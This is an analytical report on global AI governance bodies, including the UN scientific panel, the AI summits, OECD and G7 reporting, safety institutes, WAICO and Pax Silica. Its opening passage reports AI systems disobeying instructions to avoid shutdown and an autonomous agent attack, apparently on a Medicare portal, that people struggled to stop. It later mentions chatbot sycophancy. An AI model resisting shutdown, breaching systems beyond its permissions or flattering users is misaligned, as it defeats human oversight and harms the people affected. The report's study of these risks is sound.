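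The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel warned that eventually halting this attack does not show that people can reliably control agents today. Bengio said the conditions researchers had long warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His statement went further than July's report, which relied mainly on laboratory evidence of systems disobeying instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

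On the same day, members of the panel criticised apocalyptic talk about AI. Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Ressa said the truth was more nuanced than doom or indifference. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. Both positions are compatible, because a single well-documented incident shows that this kind of failure happens but is little evidence of how often it will happen or how bad it will get.

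Briefs let the panel react within weeks, but Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, to give later summits a common view of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

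The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month. It concluded that general-purpose AI had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics and coding, according to the press release from PR Newswire (2026). It also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, deepfake harassment and disruption to jobs.

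Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the two reports as a sign that forums are converging on the same list of risks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chairs both groups and the UN panel draws on the Safety Report, citing it for the evidence dilemma and for its finding that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. A sceptical government therefore has reason not to count the reports as two independent assessments.

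The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and is best suited to officials who already work on AI safety. The UN panel also has to cover benefits, development and human rights, and it reports to every UN member. Its broader scope makes its work more useful to a health ministry in a poor country, but leaves fewer pages for each subject.

### The climate panel's bargain

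Unlike these two groups, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known scientific panel in international politics, lets governments edit its text. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence and write the full reports.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
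|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in the text | None | Nominees advise; experts decide | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Pace | Yearly, with briefs in between | Second edition in February 2026 | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Main audience | All UN members, through the Global Dialogue | Governments at the AI summits | Governments, including in climate negotiations |

Line-by-line approval commits governments to a report's findings. A state that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily call it propaganda at the next round of talks. Governments do not approve the UN Scientific Panel's findings in this way, so a government that dislikes them can say that it never agreed to them. The United States can also say that it voted against appointing the panel's members.

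Oweke writes that the approval sessions have also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The process is slow, too. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the panel's two rates, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year cycle, and an IPCC-style report on AI would describe systems that nobody used any more. Line-by-line approval by consensus would also have given the United States a veto over each sentence.

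Those six or seven years allow for extensive review of drafts as well as diplomacy, and that review is a large part of why scientists trust the result. The UN panel wrote its first report in three months and consulted outside experts more widely only afterwards. It avoided government interference but gave up some of the checking.

Negotiators argued over this trade-off when they set up the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest say in how it was run and a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any channel for influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, making objections visible without changing the scientists' text. This seems a better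 model for AI than line-by-line approval, because a footnote takes days to write and does not need everyone's consent.

### Is the panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not earned the trust it asked for. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said that readers had no way to check whether the panel's members were biased, but did not accuse any member of bias.

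Their strongest evidence concerns money and personal interests. The UN panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose their interests, but the panel published no declarations for its members, so the public cannot judge them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. Several of the UN panel's members work for technology companies, which gives it more reason than most panels to follow the European agency.

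Tucker and colleagues also asked how the panel reaches conclusions. Its mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus, yet the report mostly presents a single view, and readers cannot tell which findings the members argued over. Tucker and colleagues slightly overstate the panel's disclaimer when they quote it as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording is that no member "is expected to" do so. But their criticism is still valid, because 40 experts from so many fields must have disagreed about something important.

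Other parts of the charge are weaker. The researchers say the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers existing harms only thinly, in line with the interests of prominent members. But only two of the report's eight main findings are chiefly about advanced capabilities and control. Most of the others concern concentration, inequality, disinformation and human rights. The researchers also object that the panel relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them, citing the measurement of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles. That measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models but does not build them. It would still help if the panel explained how it chose its topics and weighed its sources.

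The preliminary report partly addresses the panel's independence from governments. Members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and the UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. These are real safeguards against government orders, but they do not address the subtler influence that an employer or donor can have without giving instructions.

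Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* called the panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same ground. In its report, however, the panel describes itself as the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI's capabilities and risks regularly. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to how the panel assigns responsibility. For example, the panel's statement that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" leaves out the people who trained them.

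The panel could fix much of this itself. The founding resolution lets it write its own rules of procedure, whereas member governments write the IPCC's. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations and the arguments on each side of a dispute, which is close to what Britain asked for in February. Declarations of interest would add some paperwork but need not slow the panel's scientific work.

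The researchers propose structural changes that governments would have to make. Funding would be pooled, so that no donor could be linked to a particular output, and a firewall would separate the panel from its secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates that secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give the office this role and had wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

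## The AI summits, the G7, the OECD and the G20

AI companies have made more specific promises to small groups of governments than to the UN. They made the most demanding of these promises through the summit series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers that autumn, and the OECD now publishes companies' own reports on how they apply it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

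Britain kept the guest list short for the first summit, at Bletchley. All 28 governments represented there, including those of the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had to defend the invitation to China against members of his own party, but much of the declaration's value came from China's signature.

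Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted innovation and inclusiveness as aims alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement promising to work out by the next summit at what point a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

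France dropped the word "safety" and called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement dealt mostly with access, sustainability and jobs, and left out the work on severe risks that ministers had promised in Seoul. About 60 governments and organisations signed it, including China and the summit's co-chair, India. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

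The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India organized the declaration around seven pillars, or "chakras", including training people and widening access to AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. The United States and Britain signed this time, alongside China (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). India's IT minister called the summit a "grand success" and claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges (NewsX, *What is Delhi AI Declaration*).

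The New Delhi Declaration seems to have no settled count of signatories. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The Indian government portal Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

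| Summit | Main text | Signatories | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, from the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | United States, Britain |
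| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's impact | 88 to 91 | Neither the United States, China nor Britain |

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* attributes the changing themes to the hosts, with Britain interested in existential risk and India in development. Who attended probably mattered as well. A government whose companies build no frontier models has little use for a threshold at which to stop training them, and good reason to care about electricity, skills and investment. The United States could easily return in New Delhi because the voluntary principles required almost nothing of it.

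### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The number of companies later rose to 20. Each framework would set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

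The commitments did not set up a body to check compliance, so outside groups have done it. By late 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so about two in five signatories had missed the February deadline. SaferAI, a French non-profit, then graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

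SaferAI wants stricter risk management and chose demanding criteria, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But SaferAI also found that almost no company had named a capability level at which it would pause development, which was close to the central commitment the companies made in Seoul. Both groups assessed documents, and outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its own framework when a competitor is about to release a better model.

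### A series without a secretariat

The AI summits have no permanent staff to run them between meetings, no common budget and no founding text, so they continue only if another government volunteers to pay for the next one.

In June 2025, eight months before the New Delhi summit, Switzerland volunteered to host the 2027 summit and told its ministries to start working with India (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By January 2026 it had secured the money, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). At that summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva as the venue. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 and will work with Switzerland in the meantime (BOOM, *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*).

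The host also chooses the subject. In New Delhi, Parmelin said Geneva would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted rules. By August, his government had settled on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with prosperity and trustworthy use as its priorities. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) does not mention international law. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government accepts sponsors but says they will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

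The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue in New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can try to influence it at a series of earlier events, which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls the "Road to Geneva".

This arrangement costs little to run, and no single government can block the choice of subject. However, work begun at one summit may go unfinished. The ministers in Seoul set themselves a task with a deadline, but France had no obligation to put it on the agenda in Paris, and there was no staff to remind anyone. The International AI Safety Report has lasted better because the same chair has led it from one summit to the next.

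### The OECD's principles and partnership

The OECD has a permanent staff, which the summits lack. Its member governments adopted AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five of the principles describe trustworthy AI, including transparency, safety and respect for human rights, and the other five are recommendations to governments on research, skills and regulation.

The OECD's AI principles are non-binding, but they have spread well beyond the OECD. The EU's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system very close to the OECD's to help determine which products the law covers. The G20 based its own principles on the OECD's in 2019, so China and Russia, which are not OECD members, have endorsed much of the content.

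In 2024 the OECD also merged with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada, France and other governments had founded in 2020 to run practical projects with outside experts. The merger gave GPAI members outside the OECD, such as India, equal standing with OECD members in this work. According to the OECD, GPAI ministers have since discussed better data on computing power, research on AI agents and wider use of the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct.

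### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, G7 leaders agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include finding and reducing risks before and after release, protecting models from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the research and campaign group CAIDP, shows how later G7 presidencies took up the work.

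The leaders had no way of knowing whether anyone followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a pilot with 20 organisations, the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025.

In the first round, companies answered 39 questions in seven sections. They had to explain, among other things, how they identify risks, handle security incidents and tell users that content comes from AI. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 of the resulting reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages.

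The company attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full. Staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD may remove a company from its public listing for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to the company's own report. Evidence of either would normally have to come from another source, such as a regulator or a journalist.

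#### Who reads the reports

The reports are meant to help business customers choose between suppliers, and to help researchers and governments see what good practice looks like. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the reports do this well. They surveyed people who were mostly researchers or otherwise involved in AI, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. In the reports, companies seldom separated current practices from plans, and they described safety tests but rarely gave the results.

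The largest developers were not necessarily the most forthcoming. Some answered mainly with links to documents they had already published, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense scrutiny may prefer to manage transparency this way. A hospital comparing two suppliers might learn little more than that both have a risk committee.

Filing can still do some good inside a company. Staff who have to answer 39 questions may discover that nobody is responsible for an issue one of them covers. Bogen and colleagues found that companies valued this, and it doesn't depend on outsiders reading the report. But it is a modest benefit for a framework that the G7 set up for monitoring.

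#### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a new version, with separate sets of questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on top of them and companies that only use them. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms. These changes answer part of the criticism, because readers can now compare companies of the same type, but they do not change verification.

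More than 50 organisations pledged to file under the new version. By 19 November, the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, compared with 25 in the first round, but only about 20 of them came from organisations that had pledged. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but had not yet filed. At least nine of the original 25 had not reported again, although the OECD asks for annual updates.

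Ten of the 35 filers were French, up from none in the first round, so holding the G7 presidency seems to help a government recruit companies at home. The framework has also attracted filers well beyond AI laboratories, including the operator of the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school that has filed twice, but nobody has filed under the name of Meta or xAI. Chinese developers cannot take part because the framework is open only to organisations from OECD or GPAI members or from countries that adhere to the OECD's principles.

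### What the G7 did at Évian

In 2025, under Canada's presidency, G7 leaders named the Hiroshima process as a foundation for trust in AI. At Évian in June 2026, less than three weeks after version 2.0 launched, they left it out, as Tanner and colleagues noted. According to a G7 Research Group transcript, Macron said that the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously, so the omission did not result from one member refusing to sign.

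The leaders were more worried about security and access. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (G7, 2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine what frontier AI could do to the financial system, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Days earlier, the US government, citing national security, had told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), Anthropic then shut down two models worldwide without advance notice.

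This gave the other six governments a strong reason to talk to Washington about access. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences.

The Hiroshima process continues despite the omission, since the OECD runs it and most of the year's reports came in afterwards. But companies submit reports partly to earn a good reputation with governments, and the leaders at Évian did nothing to strengthen that incentive.

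### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up their own institutes to test advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, some of them declared that they would cooperate, and six months later they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

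Joint testing matters because two laboratories can give the same model different scores if, for example, one allows more attempts or words the questions differently. After a first exercise in 2024, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second on how to test models in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented it in Paris. The third examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity threats. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists nine of the network's ten members as participants, all except the United States.

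In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's evolving priorities, and Britain would become its coordinator. The British institute had already dropped "Safety" from its name. The American institute recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

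The institutes' work has changed less than their names, so the renaming is not much of a retreat. The American centre has just helped to develop 600 chemistry questions that test how far a model would help someone with knowledge that could also be used to cause harm. The network's third exercise dealt with the kind of agent that got into the Medicare portal. But the new names do show that governments think it has become harder to win support for work labelled "safety".

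The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises independent testers on choosing a test, recording the settings and drawing out a model's full abilities. Canada's institute argued separately for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The guide could make results from different countries comparable, but it cannot oblige a developer to hand over a model. Each institute still depends on its own government's laws or agreements for access.

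### The G20

In principle, the G20 is the best placed of these groups. Its members are the EU, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It has no permanent secretariat. The presidency changes every year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda with help from the previous and next presidents. Senior officials known as sherpas negotiate the texts by consensus, and the leaders adopt a declaration at their summit.

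South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to set up a task force on AI, data governance and sustainable development, and to launch an initiative to expand AI skills and computing power in Africa. The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November. The other leaders adopted a declaration despite American objections that they could not claim consensus without the United States.

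The United States took over the G20 presidency the following month and cut the agenda to three themes: less regulation, secure energy supplies and new technologies, including AI. It also excluded South Africa from the year's meetings. The leaders were due to meet near Miami in December 2026, before Britain takes over for 2027. At Évian, the G7 leaders named the American G20 presidency as a forum for continuing work on trade imbalances, but not on AI.

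The G20's 2019 principles therefore remain its main achievement on AI. Because the presidency rotates, each host can start an initiative that the next can easily drop. The troika of previous, current and next presidencies is supposed to prevent this, but it could hardly do so when one member had shut another out.

### Faster rules, fewer authors

The Hiroshima code supports the usual argument for clubs, that they can move faster than the UN. The G7 went from launching the process to agreeing a text in five months, whereas UN members took 11 months to agree on how the Global Dialogue would work. But the G7 and the OECD took another 15 months to open the reporting framework, in which companies describe how they follow the code, and still no one checks their answers.

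Small groups do not always agree either. Two of the G7's members rejected the Paris statement, while all the governments at Bletchley, including China's, signed a text on catastrophic risk. Shared goals seem to matter at least as much as the number of members.

The objection is that a club's rules affect people whose governments never discussed them. A company that changes its testing to follow the Hiroshima code usually changes it for customers everywhere, which may well benefit them. The problem is more serious when rules decide who can do business. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments give weight to Hiroshima reports when they award contracts. That would make the reports matter more, but it would also disadvantage a software firm that cannot file one because its country is outside the OECD's circle.

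The clubs have tried to bring in outsiders, though not the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body found in none of the main initiatives. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which Japan founded for governments that support the process's aims. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea backed the G7's growth statement at Évian. These efforts have done more to widen support for the rules than to give outsiders a say in writing them, because the G7 had finished the Hiroshima code before the Friends Group existed.

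Having a small group write technical guidance does little harm, because any country can use the institutes' advice on recording test settings and nobody loses by being left out of the drafting. But the network needed a separate exercise on languages to learn how well its methods worked outside English, and a wider membership would probably have raised the question sooner.

The case against clubs is strongest when their members are sharing out something scarce. The "trusted partners" scheme would determine who can use the best American models to defend hospitals, banks and power grids. Most of the countries that need such protection were not in Évian when the leaders discussed the scheme.

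## Groupings led by China and by the United States

Governments outside the G7 had two newer groupings to choose from in the summer of 2026. In June the United States enlarged Pax Silica, its supply-chain grouping. Three weeks later China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it presents as a response to developing countries' needs. Together the two have about 60 members, and only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both.

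### How China founded WAICO

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In it, China asked governments to keep AI under human control, to test systems according to their risk and to give developing countries a larger voice. China also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, presumably in response to American limits on chip exports.

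Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation at Shanghai's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), released there the same day, described AI as an "international public good". Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the leaders' meeting there. No other country formally announced that it would join the organisation until the signing of its founding agreement a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

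Twenty-nine governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai and outside the UN system, although its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the ceremony. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

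The Russian government described more practical functions for WAICO, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. The organization is to bring technical standards closer together, help systems from different countries work with each other and encourage open-source development. Kazakhstan's draft of the agreement limited this work to civilian AI, Kazinform reported in *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The UN's Global Dialogue has the same limit.

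The Chinese ministry's summary does not explain how members will vote, who will pay or how many ratifications the agreement needs. If every member has one vote and pays a share of the budget, a small member such as Lesotho could have some real influence over the work. If China supplies most of the money and staff, other members would probably have less say than the voting rules suggest.

China's legislature approved ratification in early November, less than four months after the signing. By then the number of founding members had risen to 38, and China was the first of them to ratify. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China was still working to get the organisation operating (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

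Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and has to notify China, the depositary (the state that keeps the treaty and receives such notices). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the two dates may have been confused.

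### Who signed, and who did not

The most complete list of the 29 founding countries is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. The list matches Reuters' count of ten African and 12 Asian founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more governments that signed two weeks later.

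| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
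| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The table lists only 37 of the 38 founders. Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Qatar and Egypt among the original signatories, but neither fits Reuters' regional counts.

WAICO's membership is strongest in Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia. No country in the G7, the EU, North America or the Pacific has signed. Pakistan is the only South Asian country to join, and India, which hosted the last AI summit, is absent. About a fifth of UN members have joined, and Kazinform reported during the drafting that up to 50 states were involved. Some governments probably want to see how WAICO works before they commit.

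### What China offered alongside

According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi promised in Shanghai the day after the signing that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years. He also said China would help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and set up centres for applying AI with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

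The training offer is modest, at seven or eight people per country each year if spread evenly over the 134 countries of the Group of 77 and China. That could still help a ministry with no AI specialists. The weather system may be more valuable, because a government can use it without first building an AI industry.

Xi made these offers to developing countries in general, so a government does not seem to need WAICO membership to benefit from them. That makes the offers more generous but gives governments less practical reason to join.

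### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and data centres. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. According to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation.

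Ten new partners joined around a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, which brought the total to 24. Putting the names given by Tanner and colleagues together with those in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) produces the full list:

- **Europe:** the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Britain
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
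- **Middle East:** Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates
- **The Americas:** the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama

Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. More than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. No African state is among the 24.

The money comes from the U.S. State Department, which took it from a fund that Congress had created under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry. The first project is Pax Pass, a system to speed trusted shipments through Panama. Shippers would get approval in advance, and officials would verify the cargo and use AI to assess its risk. If the pilot works, the State Department plans to extend it to other members.

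At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* says the statement covers pro-innovation regulation, support for start-ups and research. At least 11 of the 35 signatories must be governments that had not joined Pax Silica. According to The National, Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

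In November a smaller group went further. Ten participants, including the United States, India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called protecting both a "shared endeavor", and proposed five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to supply-chain security hubs. The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and according to a footnote, the two mean the same thing to some participants.

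### What a new member gets and gives

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Organisation founded by treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Main subject | Access to AI, standards, capacity building | Chips, minerals, infrastructure |
| What a member can hope for | A say in a new organisation and its standards; joint projects | Closer ties to American technology and investors; faster shipping; a chance at project funding |
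| What it takes on | Ratification and treaty duties | Political support for trusted suppliers and for protecting sensitive technology |

WAICO has the stronger legal form, but Pax Silica has made more progress on practical projects. The State Department invited bids for grants before China had gathered signatures for its agreement. Neither grouping guarantees its members the scarcest resources, which are advanced chips and the best models. Pax Silica's text is non-binding, so it gives partners no legal claim on American chips. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreigners, including users in countries already in Pax Silica.

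The demands of Pax Silica could also grow. In San Francisco, the signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their policies against "undue access, influence, or control" by outsiders. That promise could become expensive for a country that uses Chinese telecoms equipment or has a Chinese company running its port, even though no court could enforce it.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the AI Opportunity statement in Washington in late June, and the country joined Pax Silica at about the same time. He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, one day after his ministry's deadline for public comments on the draft.

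Profit.kz quotes Madiyev explaining that states now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to help shape international rules. Kazakhstan has its own AI law, national language models and a supercomputer, and plans a cluster of data centres with up to one gigawatt of power. Filling these centres with advanced chips is much easier with American goodwill. China, a neighbour and major trading partner, offers Kazakhstan founding membership in an organisation whose rules are still to be worked out.

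President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan sought more than membership in WAICO. In Shanghai he offered to host its first meeting in Astana, according to Ак Жайык's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports him as saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Kazakhstan also has a place on the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, so it is involved in three bodies rather than relying on one.

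This approach has had few downsides for Kazakhstan so far, since one of its two main commitments is non-binding and the other has barely begun. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but that is weak evidence that the United States has excluded it. The declaration came from a retreat for founders, and none of the other partners that joined in June, including Germany and the EU, signed it either.

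Kazakhstan would face a conflict if the United States allowed chips into the new data centres on condition that Chinese companies stay out. It would then have to weigh its ties with one side against its ties with the other. WAICO membership alone need not cause that conflict, because Kazakhstan can agree on technical standards with China without sharing American hardware with it.

Few other governments have tried the same thing. In Southeast Asia, seven countries have signed up to WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Latin America is similarly split, with Brazil in WAICO and Argentina and Chile in Pax Silica.

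### How supporters and critics see them

Supporters of WAICO begin with the same complaint that led to the Global Dialogue. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argued that developing countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is fragmented. Guterres, who does not speak for China, said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Thirteen African governments have signed, and few of them would have any part in drafting a G7 text.

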